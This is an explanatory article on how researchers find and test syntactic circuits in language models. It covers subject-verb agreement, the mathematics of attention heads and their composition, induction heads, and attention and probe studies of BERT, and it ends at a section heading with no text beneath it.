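# Syntactic Circuits in Language Models: How They Are Found and How They Are Tested

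## What a circuit is and what a syntactic circuit has to do

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. Grammar narrows the choice. After "The keys to the cabinet", the verb must be plural ("are", not "is") because it agrees with "keys", even though the singular noun "cabinet" is closer. Large models hardly ever make grammatical mistakes, as Millière notes in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), yet no engineer wrote the rules of grammar into them. Training adjusted millions or billions of numerical weights until the predictions improved, and the ability to pick the right verb form is encoded somewhere in those weights.

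Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a network does by examining its internal computations. They use the word *circuit* for a small part of a network's computation that produces one particular behaviour. A syntactic circuit performs a grammatical task, such as choosing between "is" and "are".

### Circuits in image models

The term "circuit" comes from research on vision models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted edges between them in the original network. By "feature" they meant a direction in the space of a layer's activations (the numbers the layer produces for a given picture), often a single neuron. An edge is the weight, or grid of weights, that links a feature in one layer to a feature in the next.

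The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues studied in InceptionV1 are an example of a circuit. An early layer of the model contains a family of neurons that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron to a different orientation. These neurons take much of their input from cruder curve detectors in the layers before, and a five-by-five grid of weights connects each cruder detector to each later one. If the weights between two detectors of the same orientation are drawn as a picture, the positive ones form a curve. A cruder detector that fires at any point along that curve excites the later neuron, while cruder detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit it. The weights therefore encode the rule that a long curve is present where short curves with the right tilt lie along its path. Olah and colleagues wrote that "you can literally read meaningful algorithms off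 of the weights." They also set all the weights of such a circuit by hand, following their account of how it works, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals.

The essay rests on three claims, which it presents as speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and that people can study and understand them. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third, called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models and for different tasks. The evidence for universality was only anecdotal, chiefly that curve detectors appear in four separate image networks. A known complication for the claim about features is that one neuron can respond to several different things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron that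 responds to five features connects to another that responds to five, the single weight between them could stand for 25 different connections.

Researchers studying language models took from the essay the standard that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. The essay does not discuss grammar; researchers applied circuits to syntax later, and had to adapt the idea to networks with a different design.

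### The parts of a language model

That design is the transformer, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer takes in text as *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words. For example, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". Split words would complicate a study of agreement, so *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) uses only nouns and verbs that are a single token in both singular and plural.

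The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, from a lookup table. This vector is the token's *embedding* in the strict sense, and it is the same for "cabinet" in every sentence. Writers also use "embedding" loosely for the vector at that token's position in any later layer. The strict embedding of "cabinet" contains nothing about keys, but the vector at the same position ten layers later may well contain the fact that the sentence has a plural subject.

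From the table the vectors pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer has a set of attention heads and an MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron), and both add their output to the vector that is already there. The running total at a position is the *residual stream*, a way of describing transformers that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues introduced in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). If x₀ is the embedding of a token, aₖ the summed output of the attention heads in layer k at that position, and mₖ the output of the MLP in layer k, then after n layers the vector is

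xₙ = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula with some additional notation. Like the version here, it leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step. Because the final vector is a sum, a researcher can work out how much of it came from one particular head or MLP.

An *attention head* copies information from some token positions to others. At each position, it computes a weight for every token up to that point and adds information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. In models that predict the next word, information moves only from earlier words to later ones. An *MLP* processes the vector at each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to them, and projects the result back to the original size. In work on language models, a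 *neuron* is usually one entry in that longer list, taken after the nonlinear function.

Pythia-1b, the model that Yao and colleagues study most closely, is one of a family of openly released models. It has 16 layers with eight attention heads each, or 128 heads in total. Its residual stream has 2,048 entries at every position. Each layer's MLP has 8,192 neurons, or 131,072 across the model.

After the last layer, a final matrix (the unembedding) turns the vector at the last position into one score, called a *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. The logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" equals the logarithm of the probability of "are" divided by the probability of "is". A positive difference therefore means that the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", and a larger difference means a larger ratio between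 the two. Most measurements of agreement circuits track this difference, or a closely related quantity, while something inside the model is changed.

### How the meaning of "circuit" shifted

*Zoom In* describes InceptionV1 as a network whose edges join neighbouring layers. In a transformer, each component's input is a sum that includes the output of every earlier component, so a head in layer 2 can feed an MLP in layer 11 directly. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph in which the nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs, and each node has an edge to every node downstream of it. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 such edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads.

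Early work on transformers stayed close to the older idea of a circuit as a set of connections between features. Elhage and colleagues multiplied weight matrices to find out what an attention head copies and from where, as Chen, Jin and colleagues recount in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026). *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes how later studies generalised circuits to connections between the outputs of whole components. Interpreting each component then became a separate task.

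The criterion for a circuit changed along with the nodes. Hanna and colleagues define the circuit for a task as the smallest subgraph whose behaviour matches the whole model's on that task. A task consists of pairs of inputs and a way to score the output. For agreement, one input might be "The keys on the cabinet" and its partner "The key on the cabinet", and the score is the probability of verbs that agree with the subject minus the probability of verbs that do not. A subgraph qualifies if it is faithful, meaning that the score stays close to the whole model's when every edge outside the subgraph carries values from the partner input. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits with 1–2% of the model's edges that kept at least 85% of its performance.

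The shift had several advantages. Researchers can use a score to compare rival circuits without first agreeing on what the parts mean. They can also have an algorithm search for circuits, whereas Olah and colleagues had spent thousands of hours on individual neurons. The architecture defines the heads and MLPs, so researchers don't have to settle which features exist before starting. The criterion also ties the circuit to what the model does. Researchers can train a separate classifier, called a probe, to detect from a layer's vectors whether the subject is singular or plural, but the model may never use what the probe detects. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) contrasts this weakness with the circuit approach.

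A list of edges that passes the test shows where the computation happens but not how it works. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) distinguishes circuit discovery, which finds the minimal subgraph, from mechanistic interpretability proper, which gives the subgraph's parts a human-readable explanation. Researchers understood the curve detectors well enough to rebuild them by hand, but few lists of edges come with that much understanding.

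The newer kind of circuit also depends on the set of sentences and the method used to find it. The weights between two curve detectors are the same for every image, whereas a subgraph that preserves agreement in sentences like "The keys to the cabinet" might fail on sentences with a different structure. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use "circuit" as an operational term for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance. They say that what counts as a circuit varies with how researchers draw the graph, select the edges and measure how well the subgraph matches the model.

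The criterion also does not guarantee a single answer, so a small subgraph that performs a task need not be *the* circuit for it. Chen and colleagues studied GPT-2 on a different task, in which the model reads that Mary and John went shopping and that John then gave something to somebody, and must supply the name "Mary". They found two subgraphs that each got every test sentence right with all other edges set to zero. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, and they shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%. The search deliberately penalised overlap, so two random searches would not necessarily differ this much.

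The older sense is still in use. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph whose nodes may be components or features, which covers both senses. They distinguish two lines of current work. In one, researchers look for the components that support a capability across a dataset. In the other, they trace how features combine to produce the output for a single input, which is more like the work on curve detectors. Research on agreement uses both approaches.

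### What an agreement circuit has to do

Subject-verb agreement is the rule that a verb takes the form that matches its subject: "the cat leaps" is correct and "the cat leap" is not. Yao and colleagues break the job of a minimal agreement circuit into three steps. It has to recognise and store the subject's number (singular or plural), transport that information to the position where the model predicts the verb, and license the matching form. Their example sentence, with the tokens numbered from zero, is this:

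| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The | keys | to | the | cabinet | are |

"Key" and "keys" are different tokens with different embeddings, so the input already distinguishes singular from plural. But by position 4 the model has received both a plural noun, "keys", and a singular one, "cabinet", and only "keys" should affect the verb. So the circuit needs some way to treat "keys" as the subject, either by marking it at position 1 or by selecting it when the number information moves.

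The subject's number has to move three positions, from 1 to 4. Since MLPs work on one position at a time, attention heads must move it, either in a single step or through an intermediate position such as "to". A transformer predicts each word from the vector at the position just before it, so it predicts the verb's form from the vector at "cabinet". This makes the task harder, because the wrong noun's number is most readily available there.

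The last step is to raise the score of "are" relative to "is". The same sentence could also continue with "have" or "has", or with "open" or "opens", so a circuit that handles agreement in general has to favour a whole class of verb forms rather than affect only "is" and "are".

Researchers test whether a model can do all this with *minimal pairs*, sentences that differ only in the property under study. Linguists usually pair a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The keys to the cabinet are" with "The keys to the cabinet is", and check which verb the model assigns a higher probability. Circuit researchers more often pair two correct beginnings that require different verbs, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". Only the subject's number differs, so any difference between the model's internal vectors on the two beginnings must come from that change. Yao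 and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the model assigns the right verb a higher probability in both sentences, so a model that always ranked "is" higher would fail every pair despite getting half the sentences right.

### Why neighbouring words are not enough

In "The keys to the cabinet", "cabinet" is a *distractor* (linguists also say "attractor"), a noun between subject and verb whose number may differ from the subject's. Distractors make agreement a test of grammar, because without them a model could choose the right verb from counts of which words occur side by side. "Keys are" is much more common in English than "keys is", so a table of these counts is enough to choose "are" after "The keys". After "The keys to the cabinet", the same table would give "is", because the last word is "cabinet".

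A table of longer strings still fails when the subject is far enough from its verb. One that covers five words would reach back to "keys" in this sentence but not in "The keys to the old wooden cabinet in the hall". English has no limit on how many words can separate a subject from its verb, so, as Yao and colleagues point out, simple Markov models (models that predict from a fixed number of preceding words) cannot solve the task. Most long strings are also too rare to give reliable counts, and even a window that includes both nouns gives no basis for choosing which one the verb should agree with.

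Yao and colleagues test distractors in prepositional phrases ("The keys to the cabinet are") and in two kinds of relative clause. In a subject relative clause, the subject of the sentence is also the subject of the clause ("The keys that open the cabinet are"). In an object relative clause, it is the object ("The keys that the guard carries are"). A distractor is informative only when its number differs from the subject's. In "The keys to the cabinets are", a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would still get the right answer.

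Matching the verb to the first noun is a subtler shortcut. It gives the correct verb in every sentence built like "The keys to the cabinet", with or without a distractor, but fails on "The guard's keys are", where the first noun is not the subject. If researchers test a circuit only on the first template, they can't tell whether it matches the verb to the first noun or to the subject. Yao and colleagues also tested their circuit on sentences from Wikipedia articles, where the position of the subject varies more.

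Older networks did have trouble with distractors. In 2016, Linzen and colleagues ran an early test on natural sentences from Wikipedia, using an LSTM, a type of network that predates the transformer and reads a sentence one word at a time. The version trained only to predict the next word had an error rate of 6.78%, by Millière's account, but with four distractors before the verb it did much worse than the 50% expected from guessing, probably because it was matching the verb to the intervening nouns. Versions trained on explicit examples of correct number did better, with an error rate of 17.6% on the four-distractor sentences. In 2019, Goldberg found that BERT, a small transformer, was nearly perfect on the task, with no visible decline as the number of distractors increased.

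A model can also use meaning to choose the right verb. In "The dogs in the house bark", it might choose "bark" because dogs bark and houses do not. In 2018 Gulordava and colleagues removed such hints by replacing the content words with random ones of the same grammatical form, which left the sentences grammatical but meaningless. The networks they tested, again of a pre-transformer type, lost only a little accuracy, so they must have been relying on more than familiar word combinations.

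A model can have high accuracy without following a general rule. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports that language models still struggle, unevenly, with agreement in complex structures that are also difficult for people, which may mean that the models have learned a collection of narrower patterns. Pythia-1b fits this description. At the end of training, it gets 94.8% of Yao and colleagues' test pairs right, and its errors are on sentences where the distractor and the subject differ in number. A circuit for agreement in such a model has to account for those errors as well as the correct answers.

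### Filler-gap dependencies and negative polarity items

Agreement is one of several grammatical relations that hold across a distance. Another is the *filler-gap dependency*, in which a word such as "who" or "what" appears away from the place where it belongs in meaning. In "Who did you see at the library?", "who" is the object of "see" but comes at the front, leaving a gap after "see". "Did you see at the library?" is wrong because "see" has no object. A circuit for this construction would have to detect that "who" has not yet been matched to a gap, carry that information to "see", and there raise the probability of "at" and lower that of an object. Grammar also bars gaps from certain positions, which linguists call islands, so the circuit would have to ignore the information in some places where it is available.

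A *negative polarity item* is a word like "ever" that needs a negative or similar expression elsewhere in the sentence. "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical, but "Most students have ever lived here" is not. The circuit has to carry the effect of "no" to the position before "ever". As with agreement, having the right word earlier in the sentence is not enough. "The students that no teacher knew have ever lived here" is ungrammatical because the "no" is inside the relative clause.

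Scoring these constructions takes more decisions than scoring agreement. An English verb in the present tense has a singular and a plural form, and only one is right, so the difference between their logits is a natural measure. "Ever" has no such counterpart, so researchers have to compare its probability after "No students have" with its probability after "Most students have", or choose another word to compare it with. The circuit they find may depend on that choice.

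## How a transformer can move grammatical information between words

In "The keys to the cabinet", attention heads have to carry the subject's number from "keys" to "cabinet". Elhage and colleagues worked out the mathematics of such transfers for small transformers. They rewrote the model's equations, without changing its output, as a sum in which each term represents one path from the input tokens to the predicted word.

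### Why only attention crosses positions

The attention heads' outputs are the only terms in the residual stream's sum that draw directly on other positions. The MLPs, layer normalisation and the unembedding work on one position at a time.

In the minimal pair "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", both phrases end in the same token, so their vectors at that position start out identical. Without attention, they would stay identical through every MLP, and the model would give "are" the same probability after both phrases.

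Elhage and colleagues began with a transformer that has no layers between the embedding and the unembedding. At best, it can learn how often each word follows another, and these frequencies favour "is" after "cabinet". Larger models still contain this direct path as one of the terms summed to produce the output, so the attention heads have to outweigh it when the subject is plural.

Information that a head adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a later layer can use the subject's number long after an earlier one has written it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a head typically works with 64 or 128, so different heads can use different subspaces (sets of directions) without interfering with each other.

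### Where a head attends and what it copies

Four weight matrices define an attention head: query (Q), key (K), value (V) and output (O). In most of the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, the residual stream had 768 entries and each layer had 12 heads. Q, K and V each convert a 768-entry vector into a 64-entry vector, and O converts a 64-entry vector back into a 768-entry vector.

To produce its output at position i, the head multiplies the vector xⱼ at each position j by V, adds up the results in proportion to the attention weights Aᵢⱼ, and multiplies the total by O. The attention weights are ordinary numbers and matrix multiplication is linear, so the three steps collapse into one:

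output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (OV) xⱼ

The attention weights come from the other two matrices. The head computes a score for each pair of positions by taking the dot product of a query, Qxᵢ, and a key, Kxⱼ:

scoreᵢⱼ = (Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ) = xᵢᵀ (QᵀK) xⱼ

The softmax function then turns the scores for all positions up to i into positive weights that add up to 1. Working models first divide each score by the square root of the head's dimension, here √64 = 8 (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

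Q and K appear only in the formula for the score, as the product QᵀK, and V and O appear only in the formula for the output, as the product OV. A head therefore has two separable parts, the query-key matrix QᵀK, which determines where the head attends, and the output-value matrix OV, which determines what it copies from there. Both matrices are 768 by 768 but have a rank of at most 64, so a head can read from and write to only a small part of the stream.

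Researchers can separate where a head attends from what it copies by recording all the attention weights in a real run and then holding them fixed. In a model without MLPs, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens, apart from layer normalisation, so researchers can calculate each token's contribution exactly. This holds only for those fixed weights, because changing "keys" to "key" in the input may change where a head attends as well as what it copies.

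In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found a case in which a general attention pattern moved grammatical information. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer model into small pieces and traced how it predicts "her" after "The princess lost". Attention in the last layer appears to carry the information that "princess" is female to the position of "lost". When they removed one piece of that layer's output matrix, the model's top prediction changed to "his". The query and key pieces on this path are active on almost every token, as part of a general tendency to attend to the previous word. That is enough when the noun comes just before the verb. But in "The keys to the cabinet", the word before "cabinet" is "the", so making the next verb agree with "keys" requires more selective attention.

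### A transport head in numbers

A transport head is an attention head that carries a grammatical property from one word's position to another's. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of "gender, plurality, and tense from nearby words". Later researchers have traced in detail the heads that do this for agreement.

A small example shows how the two parts of a head work together. Suppose that one direction in the residual stream, a vector u of length 1, encodes grammatical number. The vector at "keys" has a component of +1 along u, the vector at "cabinet" has −1, and the other words have 0. Suppose the head's output-value matrix doubles the component along u and removes everything else, so that OV = 2uuᵀ. The table gives two possible sets of attention weights at "cabinet".

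| Token | Number component | Attention, case A | Attention, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| keys | +1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| cabinet | −1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The, to, the (together) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Head writes along u** | | **+1.4** | **−0.2** |

In case A the head writes 2(0.8 − 0.1) = 1.4, a plural signal that favours "are". In case B it writes 2(0.4 − 0.5) = −0.2, which favours "is" and pushes the model towards an agreement error.

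The effect on the prediction depends on the unembedding. If the unembedding adds the component along u to the logit of "are" and subtracts it from the logit of "is", the head in case A raises the logit difference by 2.8, which multiplies the probability of "are" relative to "is" by about 16. In case B, the head lowers the difference by 0.4, which multiplies that ratio by about 0.67.

The head copies the same way in both cases, so the error comes entirely from the attention weights. In case A, "keys" gets eight times as much attention as "cabinet" because its score is 2.1 higher. In case B, its score is 0.2 lower than that of "cabinet". This relative drop of 2.3 is enough to turn the head's contribution from correct to wrong.

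The stream at "cabinet" already contains −1 from the word itself, so adding the head's output gives +0.4 in case A, which still favours "are", and −1.2 in case B. With this head, the total is plural only if attention to "keys" exceeds attention to "cabinet" by more than 0.5. A head can avoid this interference by reading number from one direction, u, and writing it to another, w, which later parts of the model use only for the number of the coming verb. Its matrix would be OV = 2wuᵀ.

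Elhage and colleagues used a related calculation to look for copying heads. In the example, multiplying u by OV gives 2u, so u is an eigenvector of OV with an eigenvalue of 2. When an eigenvalue is positive, the matrix keeps the direction of the corresponding pattern. They checked for positive eigenvalues in the full path from input token to logits, where such a pattern might be a contrast between singular and plural words. Attending to a word of either kind would then raise the scores of its own kind and lower those of the other. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models were copying. They considered the test strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive can still lower a token's own score.

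### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model without MLPs, every attention score depends only on two tokens and their positions. Elhage and colleagues showed that such a model amounts to a table of word pairs plus a set of "skip-trigrams", such as "keys … cabinet are", in which an earlier word and the current word together change the score of the next word. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the full output-value table for one head has about 2.5 billion entries.

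Skip-trigrams can produce agreement in simple sentences, but they can't identify a subject. After "The guard with the keys to the cabinet", the verb should be "is". "Keys" is three positions before "cabinet" both here and in "The keys to the cabinet", but it is the subject only in the shorter phrase. A head that uses only the two words and the distance between them gives "keys" the same score in both, though it might still score "guard" higher for some other reason.

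To distinguish the two sentences, a head needs information about how "keys" relates to the words around it. An earlier head can supply that information by writing to the stream. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. Let eᵢ be the embedding of the token at position i and pᵢ what an earlier head has written there, so that the stream at that position is eᵢ + pᵢ. If B stands for the later head's query-key matrix QᵀK, its score expands into four terms:

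scoreᵢⱼ = eᵢᵀBeⱼ + pᵢᵀBeⱼ + eᵢᵀBpⱼ + pᵢᵀBpⱼ

The term eᵢᵀBeⱼ is all that a one-layer model has. The others exist only because of the earlier head, and they correspond to different ways of handling agreement:

- **Key composition** (eᵢᵀBpⱼ) changes how well a position matches a query. An earlier head might mark every noun that follows a preposition, and a later head might then give marked nouns a low score. "Keys" would have the mark in the sentence about the guard but not in "The keys to the cabinet".
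- **Query composition** (pᵢᵀBeⱼ) changes what the later head matches against. An earlier head might write at "cabinet" that the word is inside a prepositional phrase, which would make the later head attend to nouns further back.
- **Value composition** changes what the later head copies. One head might move the number from "keys" to "to", and another from "to" to "cabinet".

The last term of the expansion, pᵢᵀBpⱼ, combines query and key composition. Value composition affects the output-value side, so it doesn't appear in the score. Two heads linked by value composition behave like a single "virtual" head, whose attention weights and output-value matrix are the products of those of the two real heads. If "to" puts a weight of 0.9 on "keys" in the first head and "cabinet" puts 0.5 on "to" in the second, then "cabinet" puts 0.45 on "keys" in the virtual head by that route. Elhage and colleagues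 thought virtual heads might suit small pieces of information, such as whether a text is in the past or present tense, because an ordinary head has room for far more. Grammatical number would be a similar case.

### Induction heads

The best-understood example of composition is the induction head, which continues an earlier pattern. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define it by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence of tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise the logit of the token it attends to.

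The simplest version takes two heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from each word to the one before it and copies that word's identity. At "sat", the stream now contains the information that the previous word was "cat".
2. At the second "cat", the induction head forms a query from the word "cat". The key at "sat" contains the copied "cat", so the two match and the head attends to "sat".
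3. The induction head's output-value matrix copies "sat" and raises its logit.

This is key composition. In the formula, pⱼ is the earlier head's output-value matrix times eⱼ₋₁, the embedding of the word before position j, so eᵢᵀBpⱼ is large whenever that word matches the word at position i. Elhage and colleagues checked this account in a two-layer model. In the induction heads, the matrices that do the matching and the copying both had strongly positive eigenvalues. The heads also worked on random tokens, where the model could not rely on familiar word combinations.

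Induction heads copy words without regard to grammar, but an agreement circuit could use the same arrangement, in which one head labels positions and a later head finds the right position by its label. Induction heads also show that attention weights can be misleading on their own. The induction head attends to "sat" because the word before it is "cat". Someone who looked only at the induction head's attention weights would miss the previous-token head's role.

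The mechanism has some support in trained models of realistic size. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tested models with 51 million to 7 billion parameters. In each one, removing a group of three to six heads damaged the copying ability much more than removing random heads from the same layers. This shows that the heads are necessary, but not how they are connected. Barez and colleagues note that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models with MLPs.

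Even this simple behaviour has more than one possible mechanism. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a version that uses query composition. An earlier head at the second "cat" finds the first "cat" and copies its position. The induction head then uses that position in its query to attend to the word after the first "cat". This version works only if the stream contains information about position. In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, position affected the queries and keys but was not part of the stream, so those models would have needed the previous-token version.

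### What the weights leave open

A researcher can estimate from the weights alone whether two heads are likely to compose. Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score, which for key composition is

‖B₂M₁‖ / (‖B₂‖ ‖M₁‖)

where B₂ is the later head's query-key matrix, M₁ is the earlier head's output-value matrix, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high if the earlier head writes mainly in directions that the later head's keys depend on. Their original diagram for the two-layer model showed significant composition only between one previous-token head and the induction heads. They later discovered a bug in the code behind it. The corrected diagram still showed that link, but two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

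Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, calculated such scores for every possible pair of heads in seven models. In GPT-2 small, 55% of the pairs had key-composition scores well above chance and 34% had scores well below it. For value composition, 25% were well above and 65% well below. Because so many pairs score above chance, such a score is weak evidence about any particular pair. Wang therefore compared each pair with others of the same type and distance between layers, which left 1,051 of 28,512 candidate connections. The strongest key-composition input to every induction head was the same previous-token head, as the theory predicts. But Wang describes the result as a map of the channels the weights permit, which may differ from those the model uses on a given text.

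*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) argues that the composition score can make heads hard to compare because it depends on the size of their weights, and proposes measuring only how much their subspaces overlap. The two measures give different sets of top connections in GPT-2 small. *Talking Heads* (2024) looked for signals between heads in subspaces of one or two dimensions, and found them in its examples of query and value composition but not in its example of key composition.

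A single head may not be the right unit either. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues analyzed, one head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but several other heads in the same layer also attend to that token. Removing a single piece of the query weights that spans these heads sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all of them. If a model uses several heads in the same way to move grammatical number between words, no single head will look like the one in the worked example.

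The theory also relies on simplifications. Elhage and colleagues analysed models with at most two layers and no MLPs, although MLPs contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. An MLP applies a nonlinear function, so a path through one does not reduce to a product of matrices. They also left out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector at each position by an amount that depends on the input. With it, the head's +1.4 would have less effect if the rest of the vector at "cabinet" were large.

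The worked example also assumes that number lies along a single direction. The mathematics allows this but doesn't require it, so a model could instead use separate directions for singular and plural, or different ones for different kinds of noun. A researcher can't find the direction by checking the stream's 768 entries one at a time, because the individual entries have no special meaning. Rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's output unchanged.

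The number of "keys" could therefore reach "cabinet" by several routes: through one head that recognises the subject from an earlier mark, through a chain of two heads via "to", or through many heads that each contribute a little. Elhage and colleagues had to run their two-layer model to find out whether it used virtual heads. They held the attention weights fixed, removed every path that passed through two heads in succession, and measured how much worse the predictions became. The difference was small in that model, though they expected virtual heads to matter more in larger ones.

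## Evidence from observation: attention patterns and probes

To find out which route a trained model uses, researchers can start by running it on ordinary sentences and either examining its attention weights or training a probe to recover grammatical information from its internal vectors. Stanford researchers published an influential study of each kind in 2019, both on BERT. BERT takes in a whole sentence at once and learns to fill in masked words, so its heads can attend to later words as well as earlier ones.

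### Attention heads that follow grammatical relations

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, tested each of the 144 attention heads in the base version of BERT on newspaper sentences with dependency annotations, which link each word to the word that governs it. In "The keys open the door", "keys" and "door" both depend on "open", and each "the" depends on its noun.

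For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's prediction of the linked word, which required no training. They scored each head separately on each type of link and in both directions, from dependent to governor and from governor to dependent.

A head could do well on some links just by attending to a neighbouring word, since "the" often comes right before its noun. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, using the best distance for each type of link.

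| Link | Example | Best head | Fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | the, door | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and verb | door, open | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary and verb | was, opened | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Preposition and its object | to, cabinet | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun and modifying noun | door, key | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Subject and verb | keys, open | 58.5% | 45.5% |
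| All links together | | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Some heads follow one relation closely, although nobody trained BERT on these links. No single head does well on grammar as a whole.

The link between subject and verb, which matters most for agreement, is one of the weaker results. For every link in the table except the one between a preposition and its object, the best score came from the dependent attending to its governor. Here the subject attends to the verb, so the attention head carries information from the verb to the subject, but an agreement circuit has to carry it from the subject to the verb. In a model that reads from left to right, a subject can't attend to a verb that comes after it.

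Knowledge of syntax could also be spread over many heads. To measure this, Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier to find each word's governor from a weighted combination of all the heads' attention. It was right for 61% of words. A second classifier, in which the weighting could depend on the two words involved, was right for 77%, but for only 30% with a BERT whose weights, apart from the embeddings, were random. A classifier that used the words and the distance between them, without attention, was right for 58%.

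### Sentence trees in the vectors

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for the same kind of annotation in the vectors. The links in a sentence form a tree, and the distance between two words in the tree is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (Hewitt, 2019) gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". "Store" is right next to "was" but four links away in the tree, while "chef" is one link away.

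The structural probe tests whether distances between vectors match distances in the tree. A word's vector also contains its meaning and much else, so the probe first multiplies it by a matrix B that can pick out the relevant part. If hᵢ is the vector at word i in a given layer, the aim is

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between word i and word j

Hewitt and Manning left the language model unchanged and adjusted only B to minimize the average gap between the two sides over all pairs of words in the training sentences. For a new sentence, they calculated the left side for every pair and joined the words into the tree with the smallest total distance. The score is the percentage of correct links, ignoring direction.

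The best layer of BERT's large version scored 82.5%, compared with 48.9% for a baseline that joins each word to the next. A more demanding comparison used ELMo, an older model built from LSTMs. Its first contextual layer scored 77.0%, while a layer of the same size with random weights, on top of the same word embeddings, scored 59.8%. Most of the difference must come from ELMo's training, because the probe was trained the same way on both layers.

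The syntactic information also occupies few dimensions. The vectors in BERT-large have 1,024 entries, but the probe performed no better when B mapped them to more than 64 or 128 dimensions. An attention head can read about that many, although the experiment did not test whether any head reads these.

Trees of this kind could explain how a model ignores distractors, since the verb is closer to its subject in the tree than to any noun in between. Hewitt tried the probe on four sentences with a growing number of plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. The subject and verb stayed close in the probe's trees even when the verb was wrongly plural, so BERT may be doing more than pairing the verb with a noun of the same number. Hewitt did not present this as a test of agreement, because the verb was already in the input, whereas a model that predicts the next word has to choose it.

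### Why neither result identifies a circuit

An attention head's output depends on its output-value matrix as well as its attention weights. Suppose again that "keys" has a component of +1 along a direction u that encodes number. One head puts a weight of 0.8 on "keys", but its output-value matrix shrinks that component to a tenth, so it writes 0.08 along u. Another head puts a weight of only 0.2 on "keys" but doubles the component, so it writes 0.4, five times as much as the first.

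In BERT, high attention to a token can have little effect. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention goes to a separator token that marks the end of a stretch of text. The separator appears twice in a typical input of 128 tokens, so an even spread would give it about 1/64. Clark and colleagues calculated how much small changes in each attention weight would change BERT's training loss. From layer 5 onwards, small changes in attention to the separator would barely change the loss. They suggest that heads attend to the separator when their usual function doesn't apply. In the head that links direct objects to verbs, for example, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator.

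Jain and Wallace had already questioned whether attention explains predictions. They reported in 2019 that attention weights often disagree with other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights substantially often leaves the prediction the same. Clark and colleagues replied that they wanted to know what BERT had learned, and that a head that follows a grammatical relation is interesting even if the model doesn't always use it. That is a reasonable defence of their study, but a circuit is supposed to produce the prediction, so it must consist of parts the model uses.

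Probes, too, can find information that the model doesn't use. Suppose a head writes the subject's number at "cabinet" along a direction w, and neither the later layers nor the unembedding read from w. A probe could recover the number perfectly, but erasing it from w would not change the model's choice between "are" and "is". The structural probe also learns its matrix B from annotated sentences, and may combine directions that no part of the model combines. As Hewitt puts it, a probe shows only whether the model encodes something "in a manner extractable by my probe".

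### Probe accuracy and grammatical performance

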